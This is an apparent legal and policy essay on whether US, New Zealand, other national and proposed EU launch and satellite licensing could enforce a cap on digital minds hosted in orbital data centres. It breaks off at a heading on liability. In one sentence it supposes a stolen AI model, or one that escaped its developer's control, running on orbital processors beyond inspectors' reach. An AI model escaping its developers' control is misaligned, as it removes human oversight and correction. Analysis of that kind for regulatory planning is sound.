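Public health and safety is an unpromising ground for refusing a licence. The FAA uses it to protect people from explosions, toxic propellants and falling debris. The FAA has to decide whether the launch itself would jeopardise safety, which makes it hard to refuse a computer because it might run a dangerous AI. The danger would come from the program, which need not be aboard at lift-off. No American law treats digital minds as part of the public whose health is at stake, and a law that capped their numbers wouldn't necessarily do so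 either. The safety of property is no more useful, since a communications satellite as large as a data centre might also hit another satellite.

National security is currently a much more likely ground for refusing a licence to launch computers that host digital minds. The Defense Department could object that processors beyond the reach of inspectors might run a stolen AI model, or one that had escaped its developer's control. Judges are usually reluctant to second-guess such assessments. A refusal would keep the hardware on the ground whatever the owner planned to run on it, including digital minds. But the minds that most need a welfare cap may threaten nobody, and the Defense Department would have no reason to object to a satellite hosting harmless minds, even if they were suffering.

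Foreign policy is the most broadly worded ground for refusal, because it covers national interests even where the country has signed no treaty. Suppose a president announced that the United States was negotiating a ban on hosting digital minds in orbit. The State Department could object that launching such computers would undermine the talks, and the FAA might refuse a licence without any new law. The next president could abandon the policy just as quickly. In 2026 the government's stated aim is to launch more, so this ground is of little use for now.

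No treaty limits digital minds, so the ground of international obligations does not yet cover them. If one did, this would probably become the best of the five grounds for refusing a launch. The FAA already applies a vague treaty duty, the Outer Space Treaty's requirement that states avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. According to the FAA's guidance, the State Department reviews missions for compliance, often with a technical assessment from NASA, and operators heading for the Moon's poles should list the organic substances on board. A treaty cap on digital minds could work similarly if some agency could assess minds as NASA assesses contamination.

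A cap that Congress enacted without a treaty might not fit any of the five grounds. It would work better through the requirement that a payload have all its other licences. Congress could require anyone hosting digital minds to get a permit from a specialist agency, and the FAA would then only have to check that the permit existed, without deciding what counts as a mind. The law would need to say that the permit is required before launch, because a launch licence obliges its holder to follow only those payload laws that are "related to launching or reentering a payload". Otherwise, an operator could argue that it needed no permit until the minds started running.

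The extent of the FAA's present power to refuse a payload is also somewhat uncertain. The statute requires the Secretary to check that a payload has its licences, and lets the Secretary prevent a dangerous launch "if no license, authorization, or permit is required". Nearly every satellite needs a radio licence, so read literally, this power would cover almost none of them. The FAA reads its authority more broadly and applies both conditions to private payloads. It can also cite its power to add licence requirements that protect safety, security or foreign policy. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition, suspension, and end of launches*, it may halt a licensed launch immediately on similar grounds, and the order stays in force during an appeal. But since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous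 statute, and a company that stood to lose a fleet of data centres would have a strong reason to challenge the FAA's reading in court.

### Payloads the FAA does not judge

The FAA does not apply the five grounds to aspects of a payload that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or the Commerce Department regulates. For an orbital data centre, this excludes the radio links, which the FCC licenses, and any cameras pointed at Earth, which Commerce regulates. The FAA can still review the processors, because neither agency regulates computing in orbit.

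A recent FCC decision supports this reading. Reflect Orbital wanted to fly a test satellite that reflects sunlight towards the ground, and opponents raised concerns about its effects on astronomy, wildlife and aviation. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) that the FCC approved the satellite and held that most objections to the reflector were outside its authority over communications. If the FCC doesn't regulate a satellite's mirror, it presumably doesn't regulate a satellite's processors either, so the exemption does not stop the FAA from considering them.

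That could change if Commerce began to license what satellites do in orbit. Commerce would then regulate the computing, and the FAA could no longer apply its own grounds for refusal, though it would still have to check that the operator had Commerce's licence. A legislature that wanted a cap might prefer this arrangement if it gave Commerce the power to enforce the cap. But a Commerce licensing scheme that ignored digital minds would weaken the FAA's review, which is the only one that might have stopped them.

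The exemption for payloads that the US government owns or operates is more serious. If the Defense Department bought a constellation of data centres, the FAA would not review them. An instance cap that relied on launch licensing would therefore bind private companies but not the government, unless Congress applied the cap to federal agencies directly.

### The ban on advertising in space

Congress has already barred one kind of payload because of its purpose. The U.S. Code's *Space advertising* section prohibits the Secretary from licensing the launch of material meant for "obtrusive space advertising", defined as advertising that people on the ground can recognise without a telescope. The Secretary also may not waive the licence requirement for such material, and licence holders may not launch it. Logos on rockets and satellites remain legal. In *It's a Bird, It's a Plane, It's an Advertisement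 in Space*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says a plan for satellites that would form brand logos in the night sky is unlikely to be lawful in the United States.

The regulator must refuse a licence to launch a billboard into orbit, even if nobody shows that it would hurt anyone or damage national security. Congress imposed this ban because it disliked the purpose, and it could do the same for satellites meant to host digital minds above a cap. Because a US ban would not stop launches from other countries, Congress also asked the President to negotiate the same prohibition on billboards with foreign launching nations. A quarter of a century later, no such treaty appears to exist.

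A ban on hosting digital minds could copy the principle of the ban on orbital billboards more easily than its wording. A billboard has to be bright and legible, so an inspector can recognise it before launch and people can see it from the ground afterwards. Inspecting a processor doesn't reveal what it will be used for, so a similarly worded ban would catch only applicants who admitted that they were hosting digital minds.

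Congress could instead base the permit requirement on computing power, for example by requiring one for any satellite capable of more than 10¹⁶ operations a second. The test satellite Starcloud-1 performs about a tenth of that and would need no permit. SpaceX's AI1 design would exceed the threshold a hundredfold, on the 4-bit figure used earlier. An evader could spread the minds over many satellites, each just under the threshold. But if each mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, running 10,000 of them would take at least 1,000 such satellites, compared with ten AI1 satellites, and a launch programme of that size would be hard to overlook. The drawback is that every large data-centre satellite would need a permit, including those that never host a mind.

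### Human remains on the Peregrine lander

A dispute over human ashes suggests what happens when people object to a payload and no such rule exists. In December 2023 Buu Nygren, the president of the Navajo Nation, asked NASA and the Department of Transportation to delay the launch of Peregrine, an Astrobotic lunar lander carrying human remains for two memorial companies, Celestis and Elysium Space. The Moon is sacred in Navajo culture, and Nygren regarded leaving remains there as desecration. NASA had apologised to the Navajo in the 1990s for sending some of the geologist Eugene Shoemaker's ashes to the Moon, and promised to consult them in future.

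NASA was paying to send instruments on Peregrine, but its officials replied that they had no control over the private cargo. The White House met with the Navajo government, but the rocket still took off on 8 January 2024 with the remains on board. Peregrine failed to reach the Moon only because it leaked propellant.

None of the FAA's grounds clearly covered the objection. Desecration does not threaten public safety or property, and American law does not treat the Navajo Nation as a foreign state, so foreign policy was not an obvious ground either. Two months later, the FAA introduced its requirement for a complete manifest, citing the growing number and complexity of payloads. It did not mention Peregrine. The requirement makes the FAA more likely to know about an unusual cargo but gives it no new ground for refusing one.

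People who objected to an orbital data centre on behalf of the minds inside it would be in a weaker position than the Navajo Nation was. The Navajo had an elected government and an earlier promise from NASA, and nobody denied that the cargo they objected to was on board. Advocates for digital minds would have to show that the satellite would host minds at all. Even if the FAA accepted everything they said, it could still have no ground for refusing the licence.

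### Limits on the number of Starship launches

The United States already limits how often Starship may fly. Site approvals allow 25 launches a year from SpaceX's base in Texas, 44 from Kennedy Space Center and 76 from the neighbouring Cape Canaveral Space Force Station, or 145 in all. These limits apply whatever is on board, so an operator cannot get round them by misdescribing a payload.

The current launch limits would slow the growth of orbital computing considerably. Even Forethought's slow scenario needs about 1,095 Starship launches in 2031. At the same load per flight, 145 launches would carry about 530 megawatts, or 3,500 satellites like AI1. If each mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a year's launches could host 3.5 million minds. Since the satellites last about five years, the fleet would level off at roughly 18 million minds if the limits didn't change. Fuller loads could triple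 that total. Either total would be well above a cap of one million, but far below the billions that a legislature might fear most.

The limits do almost nothing to stop an evader who needs only ten AI1 satellites, since all ten would take up less than half of one such flight. SpaceX also decides how to divide its flights between data centres, internet satellites and other cargo, so a limit on launches limits computers only indirectly.

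The limits are also easier to raise than they look. They come from environmental reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an agency to study a project's effects before approving it but does not forbid the project. If SpaceX wants more flights, it proposes a higher number and the agency studies the effects. The FAA raised the Texas limit this way in 2025, from 5 to 25. A government that wanted to restrict orbital computing by quantity would do better to limit the processors or electrical power launched each year, under a law written for that purpose.

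### Deregulation since August 2025

US launch policy is moving away from such restrictions. In August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14335, which aims to substantially increase launches and new kinds of space activity by 2030, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Executive Order Aims to Accelerate Commercial Space Development Through Deregulation* (2025). The order directs the Transportation Department to loosen Part 450 and speed up environmental reviews. It also calls for a simpler way to authorise missions that existing rules do not clearly cover, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Enables Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (2025) calls novel space activities.

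In July 2026 the Transportation Department proposed a rule (FAA, 2026) that would waive 13 laws for launch licences, including the National Environmental Policy Act, the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Air Act. The FAA received more than 10,000 comments within about a week, and appears not to have issued a final rule by mid-November. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes that the waiver would apply generally rather than case by case, and expects lawsuits over whether the Secretary has the authority to issue it. If the rule takes effect, the FAA could approve more Starship flights without the studies that led to the current limits.

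The FAA proposed five more changes to Part 450 in October, covering safety analysis, lightning, blast effects and electronic applications (ExecutiveGov, *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing*). Three proposals in November cover when to abort a flight and the risk from re-entering spacecraft. None of the eight would change the grounds for refusing a payload. But *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that a larger overhaul is due in 2027. That overhaul could affect the payload review.

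More launches may weaken the payload review even if the rules stay the same. The FAA expects to license 10,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2035, or about 27 a day, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. The regulations already let the FAA assess a class of payloads together, and it would probably do so more often with that many flights, particularly for thousands of near-identical satellites. Each payload would still be subject to a check before launch, but that check could become little more than comparing the payload with the approved description.

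The legal power behind the July proposal threatens an instance cap more than the proposal itself does. The Secretary may decide by regulation that a requirement of federal law will no longer be a condition of a launch licence, after consulting the responsible agency and finding that the requirement is not necessary to protect public health and safety, property, national security or foreign policy. A cap meant to protect digital minds from suffering could easily be found unnecessary for those purposes. A Secretary who wanted more launches could therefore remove it from licensing without asking Congress, although running the minds would still be illegal. The Secretary cannot remove the advertising ban this way, because Congress wrote that it applies notwithstanding anything else in the launch statute or any other law. A cap enforced at launch would need the same clause.

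## The US radio licence and the missing licence for activities in orbit

On 25 November 2026 the FCC, the US radio regulator, gave Starmind its first federal approval. Starmind is SpaceX's planned constellation of a million data-centre satellites. Private American satellites need the FCC's permission to transmit by radio, and operators usually seek it well before launch. The FCC doesn't appear to have considered which programs the satellites would run, and on its own reading of the law it could not have refused permission on that ground. Enforcing an instance cap in orbit would require a licence for activities there, which Congress has debated for about ten years but never created.

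### What SpaceX asked for

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to operate up to a million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Lasers would carry data between the satellites and to SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which would pass it to the ground. The new satellites would use radio only as a backup, mainly for control, and SpaceX told the FCC that none would transmit by radio in normal operation. The licence it applied for legally covers only this backup use of radio, though newspapers described it as permission for a million data centres.

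SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive several of its rules. It wanted to skip the processing round, in which the FCC considers rival applications for the same frequencies together, because an earlier licence would bring energy-efficient AI computing to customers sooner. It wanted to avoid the deadlines for launching its satellites and the bond that an operator can lose if it misses them.

Amazon's satellite internet business, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all petitioned the FCC to refuse SpaceX's application. The concerns were partly about collisions, failed disposal and the risk of casualties (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*). Amazon doubted that SpaceX could ever deploy the whole constellation (International Business Times UK, *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions*,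 2026). The astronomers expected the satellites to be very bright, and feared that waste heat from the computers would interfere with infrared telescopes. SpaceX called the environmental objections "baseless fearmongering" (quoted in the Center for Space Environmentalism's reply, 2026). None of these objections concerned what the computers would run.

### What the FCC granted and withheld

The most detailed press account of the order is *Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind triển khai một triệu trung tâm* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới. The FCC approved all one million satellites, at altitudes of up to 1,002 kilometres. The satellites may use radio for backup and emergency control, but SpaceX must stop transmitting if another operator documents interference. The FCC also waived its processing-round and bond requirements for SpaceX.

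The FCC postponed its decision on satellites above 600 kilometres, a band that includes most of the proposed altitude range. American rules require a satellite in low orbit to re-enter the atmosphere within five years of finishing its work. SpaceX wanted the option of moving its higher satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead. The FCC found that SpaceX had not shown this to be safe, and told it to file a complete debris plan before launching anything to those altitudes.

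The re-entry rule is meant to limit debris, but it would also matter to a regulator of digital minds because re-entry destroys the processors. A satellite retired to an orbit around the Sun would still have sunlight, and its owner could leave programs running on any processors that still worked.

Neither Báo Mới nor Trading Center's *SpaceX, via libera FCC a 1 milione di satelliti per data center* (2026), an Italian account that cites the order by page and paragraph, mentions any condition on the programs, the customers or the amount of computing. Such a condition would have been the most unusual part of the order, so at least one of them would probably have mentioned it. SpaceX must report twice a year on close approaches, failed satellites, re-entries and the number of satellites deployed. A regulator could combine that number with the computing power of each satellite to estimate the maximum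 number of minds the fleet could host, but neither account indicates that the FCC asked for the computing power.

### Deadlines that require more satellites

SpaceX dropped its request for an exemption from deployment deadlines on 19 October and asked instead for the schedule in rules the FCC adopted in July. It must have one satellite operating by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. If it misses any of these dates, the licence lapses.

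The FCC sets such deadlines to stop companies from holding frequencies that they don't use. But the deadlines would hinder an effort to limit digital minds, because SpaceX would lose its licence if it launched too few computers. If each satellite matched SpaceX's AI1 design and each mind needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, the 100,000 satellites due by 2035 could host 100 million minds, a hundred times the illustrative cap of one million. Nothing in the radio rules would penalise SpaceX for exceeding that cap.

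SpaceX may well launch too few satellites to meet the FCC's deadlines. The current limits on Starship flights would keep only about 17,000 satellites in operation, or about 52,000 with fuller loads. Trading Center calculates that a company with 500,000 satellites in 2038 would have to add 250,000 a year to finish on time, which would take more than 10,000 flights a year at about 24 satellites per flight. Either the launch limits will rise enormously or the FCC will have to extend its deadlines, as it can for good cause. The figure of one million satellites is a ceiling and a poor forecast of how much computing will be in orbit.

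### Which harms the FCC may consider

Under the Communications Act, the FCC may grant a licence only if doing so serves the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". The FCC reads those words narrowly, though on their own they could cover almost any harm, including harm to digital minds. Its *Order and Authorization* (2026) for Reflect Orbital, the company with the sunlight-reflecting test satellite, explains this narrow reading.

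The FCC reasons that the public interest cannot give it powers that the rest of the Act withholds, and the Act is about radio communication. It must therefore license the satellite's transmitters and receivers, but its authority "does not inherently extend to all activities that a spacecraft conducts in space". It cites, among other cases, a 2005 appeals court decision on digital televisions. The FCC had ordered manufacturers to make televisions obey a copy-protection signal, and the court held that the FCC's power over signals did not extend to the internal design of the machines receiving them. An orbital data centre is also a machine attached to a receiver, so if the FCC ordered SpaceX to install software that counted running minds, SpaceX could cite that decision against the order.

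Debris is the only subject besides radio that the FCC reviews in detail. The FCC justified this in 2004 by saying that debris can damage satellites and interrupt their communications. The same reasoning would not apply to digital minds, because a satellite transmits in the same way whether or not its processors are running one.

In Reflect Orbital's case, astronomers also warned that someone looking at the mirror through a large telescope could damage their eyes. The FCC answered that this risk was too remote from its authority over radio, and also very unlikely with a single satellite. It is hard to see how the suffering of a computer program could come under that authority if a possible injury to a person's eyes does not.

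| Objection | Reflect Orbital, July 2026 | Starmind, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Radio interference | Considered and rejected for lack of evidence | Considered and dealt with by conditions |
| Collisions and debris | Considered; plan approved | Considered; plan approved below 600 km |
| Optical astronomy | Outside its authority | Answered by SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation |
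| Eye injury | Outside its authority | – |
| Waste heat | – | Unrelated to radio |
| Commercial prospects | Not for the FCC to decide | Outside its authority |
| Environmental harm from activity in orbit | Outside its authority | Outside its authority |

When the FCC rejected an objection in the Reflect Orbital case, it usually added that, even if it had the authority, the objectors had not proved the harm. The Communications Act puts the burden on anyone who opposes a new technology to show that it is against the public interest. Advocates for digital minds would have to meet that burden on behalf of beings that many people do not believe exist.

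A company could perhaps bind itself through its licence application. Reflect Orbital had promised to coordinate with NASA and the National Science Foundation, and its licence requires it to keep the commitments it made in its application. An operator might similarly promise to stay below an agreed number of minds, though one that meant to evade control would have no reason to do so. If the FCC had no power to impose that limit, the operator could also dispute the FCC's power to enforce it. SpaceX's promise has not reassured the astronomers, who complain in International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) that the Starmind licence contains no formal duty to coordinate.

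The FCC's method is also badly suited to limiting totals. It allows each satellite a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 of causing a human casualty when it falls, and doesn't add the risks together. A million satellites that only just met the limit would be expected to cause about 100 casualties. Starmind's real figure should be far lower, since SpaceX intends the satellites to burn up completely and will aim them at the ocean. But the FCC takes the same approach to crowding in orbit. Báo Mới reports that the FCC's rules set no limit on how many satellites may share similar orbits, and that its Space Bureau declined to set one in a single company's licence. An instance cap limits a total, so Congress would have to change the FCC's method as well as add instances to what it regulates.

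### Whether environmental law applies in space

The National Environmental Policy Act, the source of the current limits on Starship launches, has caused a similar dispute over the FCC's responsibilities. The FCC's rules normally exempt satellites from environmental review, but objectors can ask for a study if they show that the effects may be significant. In August 2025 the FCC proposed to exempt operations in space altogether.

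Satellite operators, including SpaceX and Amazon, supported the exemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Satellite Operators Urge FCC to Exempt Them From NEPA Review* (2025) reports that several argued that space lies outside US territory and therefore outside the Act. The American Astronomical Society replied that many of the effects occur in the United States, where debris can land and launches and re-entries leave metal vapour in the air. The attorneys general of 17 states and the District of Columbia also opposed the exemption.

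In July, the FCC avoided that question in the Reflect Orbital case. It found that it had to study only the effects of licensing a radio, not those of the mirror. It then assumed for the sake of argument that the Act did cover the mirror, and found no convincing evidence that one satellite would do significant harm. In November it went further and, according to Báo Mới, held that activity in space outside US territory does not need review and that launch effects are the FAA's responsibility. Conley (2026), in *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval*, quotes a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice who says the law requires the FCC to consider all the risks. The courts may have to settle the dispute.

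The FCC's answer depends on the FAA reviewing the environmental effects of launches. But under the Transportation Department's July 2026 proposal, launch licences would no longer require environmental review either. If courts uphold both positions, no agency would have to study the environmental effects of launching and operating a million satellites.

Winning this argument would do little for digital minds. The Act requires an agency to study a project's effects on the human environment, and no agency has treated the experiences of a computer program as one of those effects. A review would give opponents time and might make SpaceX publish more about its hardware, but the FCC could still approve the satellites afterwards.

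### Satellites that use only lasers

Starmind needs an FCC licence because it has a backup radio, but a satellite without a radio probably would not. The Communications Act forbids unlicensed transmission "by radio", and the FCC's rules define radio waves as those below 3,000 gigahertz. The infrared lasers on satellites operate at around 200,000 gigahertz. The FCC can punish a company that operates an unlicensed radio transmitter, as it did in 2018 over Swarm's satellites, but a laser is not a radio transmitter under the FCC's definition.

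The FCC might try to regulate such a satellite indirectly. The Act's definition of radio communication includes services and equipment "incidental" to a transmission. If a laser-only data centre sent its results through Starlink, which uses radio to reach the ground, the FCC could argue that the data centre was incidental to Starlink's service, but its reading of the Act in the Reflect Orbital case would make that argument awkward. It could more easily put conditions on Starlink's own licence, though a condition about which programs Starlink's customers may run would meet the same objection as before. An operator could also avoid radio entirely by sending data by laser straight to a receiver on the ground, but clouds would often interrupt the beam.

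Most companies would not want to give up the radio, because a satellite that has started to tumble cannot keep a narrow laser beam on target. SpaceX warned the FCC that strict limits on its backup radio could cause it to lose satellites. An evader with ten satellites might accept that risk, even if the processors and launch cost about $7 million per satellite.

Leaving out the radio would, however, give the FAA more authority over the satellite. By statute, the Secretary of Transportation may stop a dangerous payload that needs no other licence, and that power clearly covers a satellite without a radio. The FAA's exemption for matters that the FCC regulates would also no longer apply, so the FAA could examine the whole satellite, including its plan for avoiding debris. It would still need one of its existing grounds to refuse the satellite. A laser-only design would therefore avoid the FCC,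 but an operator launching from the United States would still have to satisfy the FAA.

### Proposals for a mission licence

Besides launches and radio, the United States licenses satellite cameras that observe the Earth. A data-centre satellite without such a camera needs no other licence. The astronomical society pointed to this gap when it urged the FCC to consider how satellites affect telescopes, arguing that no other licensing agency was in a position to do so. The gap also makes it harder for the United States to show that it meets its duty of continuing supervision under the Outer Space Treaty. Launch and radio licences together may count as authorization, but no agency supervises what an orbital computer does once it is running.

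The usual proposal for filling the gap is mission authorization, a licence for what a spacecraft does in orbit, separate from its launch and its use of radio. In 2016 the Obama White House recommended that the Transportation Department grant such licences in a process based on the FAA's payload review. The House of Representatives preferred the Commerce Department, and in 2018 it passed the American Space Commerce Free Enterprise Act. The act would have had Commerce certify private space missions, with breach of the Outer Space Treaty as the main ground for refusal. The Senate did not pass it, and a similar House bill in 2023 was approved in committee but did not advance further.

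In 2023 the Biden White House proposed dividing this licensing between two departments. Transportation would have licensed human spaceflight and the transport of goods in space, and Commerce would have licensed most uncrewed activities that had no regulator, presumably including orbital data centres. Congress did not adopt that plan either.

President Trump's executive order of August 2025 gave Commerce 150 days to propose a process for authorising novel space activities. Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Orbit*, a legal article on orbital data centres, describes that work as part of a policy debate that is still open after nearly a decade of attempts in Congress to pass a comprehensive commercial space law. No general mission licence appears to have existed when the FCC approved Starmind. The president can order Commerce to use its existing powers, but Congress would probably have to pass a law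 before Commerce could forbid a private company to run a computer in orbit.

### What a rule on digital minds would need

A mission licence would enforce an instance cap only if Congress drafted it carefully. Congress would first have to decide whether it covers satellites that already have a radio licence. Legislators might exempt them to avoid duplication, and Starmind would then not need a mission licence. The law would also have to cover satellites that communicate only by laser.

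The grounds for refusal matter even more. Under the 2018 bill, Commerce could have done little about digital minds, because no treaty limits them. Congress would have to make the cap, or the welfare of digital minds, a ground for refusing a mission, and choose an agency that can judge whether a program counts as a mind. Commerce has staff who understand processors, because it controls exports of advanced chips, but it has no comparable experience with minds. Its job of promoting the space industry would also give it a reason to approve doubtful cases.

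Unlike the FAA's form, the application would need to ask for processing power, memory and the names of everyone who may load programs. A short deadline for decisions could also defeat the licence's purpose if missions won automatic approval when the agency missed it, because a complicated data centre would then have a better chance of approval than a simple satellite.

Most of all, the licence would have to cover changes of use. A radio licence can last 15 years because a transmitter's frequencies and power rarely change, but the owner of an orbital data centre can replace every program on it in an afternoon. To prevent repurposing, Commerce would have to require the operator to get new approval before loading digital minds, and would need a way to detect whether the operator had loaded them without it.

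## Launching from another country

Launch licensing as a control relies on no launching State accepting what another has refused. That coordination would probably fail today against a small fleet, because one willing country with a medium-sized rocket could launch it. New Zealand's government could probably refuse a satellite on the grounds that it would host digital minds. Most other licensing laws protect people, property, national security and treaty commitments, so officials elsewhere would struggle to justify the same refusal. A treaty could give officials in several countries that justification at once, since many of these laws already prohibit launches that breach international obligations.

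### New Zealand's national-interest test

New Zealand matters more to launch control than its size suggests. Rocket Lab launches its Electron rocket from the Māhia Peninsula. In the National Party's *Space launch limits increased to support growth* (2026), the space minister, Judith Collins, calls the country the world's third most frequent launcher of orbital rockets. The New Zealand Parliament's *Outer Space and High-altitude Activities Act 2017* requires a permit for every payload launched from the country. The permit covers the satellite's operation in orbit as well as its launch, so New Zealand already has something like the mission licence that the US Congress has debated for a decade.

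The Minister for Space decides each application. The operator must manage the satellite safely, have a plan for limiting debris and act consistently with New Zealand's international obligations. Even if the operator meets these conditions, the Minister may decline the permit if not satisfied that the operation is in the national interest. The Act lets the Minister weigh economic benefits and risks to security and international relations. Unlike the American payload review, it also lets the Minister weigh "any other matters that the Minister considers relevant", which could include the welfare of digital minds.

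New Zealand has also published a list of payloads that it will not permit. According to MBIE's *National interest*, a guidance page from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, these are payloads that:

- contribute to nuclear weapons programmes or capabilities;
- are intended to harm, interfere with or destroy other spacecraft, or space systems on Earth;
- are intended to support particular defence, security or intelligence operations that are contrary to government policy;
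- have an intended use that is likely to cause serious or irreversible harm to the environment.

The last three depend on what the owner intends to do with the satellite. None of the four covers digital minds, but the list is Cabinet policy, so Cabinet could presumably add a fifth item without going back to Parliament. Cabinet has also adopted the principle that authorised space activities should reflect New Zealand's values. A minister could cite the country's animal welfare law, which has recognised animals as sentient since 2015, to argue that those values extend to non-human suffering.

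Nobody knows whether such a refusal would hold up in court. MBIE's *National interest considerations* reported in June 2024 that the government had never declined an application as contrary to the national interest. When the payload policy was new, an official told the Gisborne Herald that every payload already permitted would pass it. One of the Act's purposes is to help a space industry develop, and a company refused a permit because of a digital mind's feelings would probably cite this in court.

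### How New Zealand's officials judge what a satellite is for

For each application, MBIE's officials write a summary of what the payload can do and what its owner intends to do with it. They describe the mission, size, power supply, communications, propulsion and any sensors, then send the summary to other agencies. The published list of what the summary covers does not include processing speed or memory, but the power supply limits how much computing the satellite can do, and officials can request more information.

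Satellite cameras are the closest precedent for orbital computers, because their owners also sell a general service to many customers. MBIE's *Commercial remote sensing payloads* says that when officials decide on a permit, they largely cannot know how people will use the images. An operator may have thousands of customers who change frequently, so instead of assessing each one, officials limit what the satellite can do, such as the sharpness of its commercial images, and examine how the operator vets its customers. A standard condition forbids sales to terrorist organisations and anyone under sanctions.

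The Minister could treat an orbital data centre in much the same way, by limiting its computing power, requiring the operator to vet whoever loads programs, and forbidding it to host minds above a cap. But the limit on computing power might not last. Officials look more closely at a camera if it can do more than those already on the market. If they judged processors the same way, one that seems exceptional in 2027 would be unremarkable once other companies had launched thousands like it.

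New Zealand also relies on other countries' licences. If an American operator holds a US licence for its cameras, MBIE considers that the US restrictions address many of New Zealand's concerns. But the United States does not license computing in orbit, so MBIE would have no US restrictions on a data centre's computing to rely on.

A government advisory committee on disarmament raised a more basic objection in 2022. RNZ's *National appears to abandon plans to streamline space launch permits* (2024) reports that the committee thought the system relied too much on trusting applicants about what sealed payloads contained. The committee urged officials to consider how an owner could use a satellite, as well as how the owner intended to use it. If officials applied that test to orbital computers, they would have to treat almost every large one as a possible host for digital minds.

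The National Party had campaigned to replace the minister's case-by-case approvals with fixed criteria, but its government appeared to have dropped the plan by September 2024. Fixed criteria would have made it harder to refuse a kind of payload that their drafters hadn't foreseen.

New Zealand's rockets could contribute only modestly to an illegal population. In 2026 the government raised its limit on total launches from 100 to 1,000. The limit exists because of the debris that launches drop. The Ministry for the Environment's *Government increases space launch limit* forecasts that the country will reach the new limit in 2050 at the earliest. On the earlier estimate, an Electron could carry computers for about 140 minds. If all 900 extra launches carried such computers at an even rate until 2050, and each satellite lasted five years, about 26,000 minds would be running at any time. That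 is more than the illustrative tolerance of 10,000, but it would require every flight from the country to carry these computers.

### Payload reviews in five other countries

The laws of the United Kingdom, France, Japan, India and China leave officials less openly free to consider a payload's purpose, except in Japan.

| State | Who decides | Main grounds | Whether purpose counts |
|---|---|---|---|
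| New Zealand | Minister for Space | Safety, debris, treaties, national interest | Yes, in law and published policy |
| United Kingdom | Civil Aviation Authority, with a minister's consent | Safety, national security, treaties, national interest | Through security or the national interest |
| France | Minister responsible for space, after a technical check by the space agency | Safety, public health, environment, national defence, treaties | Mainly where it affects defence or treaties |
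| Japan | Prime Minister, through the Cabinet Office | Safety, treaties, principles of national space law | Yes, in law |
| India | IN-SPACe, a government authorisation body | Safety, national security, foreign policy, treaties | Through security or foreign policy |
| China | The state agency for defence science and industry | National security, national interest, foreign policy, treaties | Through any of these |

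Britain's rules are the closest to New Zealand's. The Space Industry Act 2018 bars the regulator from licensing an activity contrary to the national interest, and a minister could argue that hosting illegal minds is such an activity. But the British government has not published a comparable policy on digital minds or orbital computing, and the regulator's main concern is safety. France's 2008 space operations law would be harder to use. A French minister could refuse a launch that might compromise national defence or France's international commitments, but it is less clear that a minister could refuse one only because it would cause suffering on board.

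Under Japan's Space Activities Act of 2016, a satellite can be approved only if the owner's intended use fits the principles of an earlier law, the Basic Space Act, which include peaceful use, international cooperation and the development of human society. An official could perhaps cite those principles to refuse a license for a satellite hosting mistreated minds. But a company could answer that the minds' labour would benefit human society, and the text would give that argument some support.

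India long relied on government policy instead of a space statute. IN-SPACe, which the government set up in 2020, authorises private launches and satellites under a 2023 policy and 2024 guidelines. Policy is easier to change than legislation, so India could quickly add or drop a rule on digital minds. China's 2002 measures for civil launches are broad enough to cover almost any payload the government objects to. The Chinese government also owns the country's main launch company, so it rarely needs to refuse a licence to stop a flight.

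No government in the table is known to have used these powers against a payload because of the programs it would run. The laws share a requirement to respect international obligations. A binding treaty limiting digital minds would therefore give officials in most of these countries, and at the American FAA, a ground for refusal that their licensing laws already recognise. Without such a treaty, each government would have to decide for itself that the minds matter.

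### The proposed EU Space Act

The European Commission proposed a common space law for the EU in June 2025, but it had not become law by late November 2026. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* reports that the European Parliament's industry committee approved its version on 19 November by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and backed opening negotiations with the member states in the Council. In May, the member states still disagreed about the law's scope and about satellites with both civil and military uses (US Office of Space Commerce, *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)*). The EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, had hoped for an agreement in the second half of 2026 (Agence Europe), but that now looks difficult.

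The proposed act concerns safety, protection against disruption such as cyberattacks, and sustainability. None of these is an obvious reason to refuse a well-built satellite because it hosts digital minds. The committee's version could make scrutiny harder. The law firm WH Partners explains in *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026) that certain applications could count as approved if the authority missed its deadline. Automatic approval would favour complicated satellites, as with an American mission licence.

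The act would, however, introduce a method that a group of states with a cap on digital minds could copy. Foreign operators would have to meet European requirements, or come from a country whose rules the EU considers equivalent, before they could sell in the European market. The committee wants to limit these equivalence decisions to four years, with a single one-year extension, and to grant them only where European operators get access in return. A similar law could shut an orbital computing company out of Europe unless its home state enforced the cap, but it would put no pressure on an evader who sells nothing there.

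UNN's *US opposed the EU's new space law*, citing the newsletter Rapporteur, reports that on the day of the committee's vote, a dozen American officials met European diplomats to oppose the act's rules for foreign satellites. The officials pointed out that American space law does not impose such requirements outside the country. If the United States resists European rules on debris from American satellites, it would probably also resist European rules on the programs those satellites run.

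### Why liability does not protect digital minds

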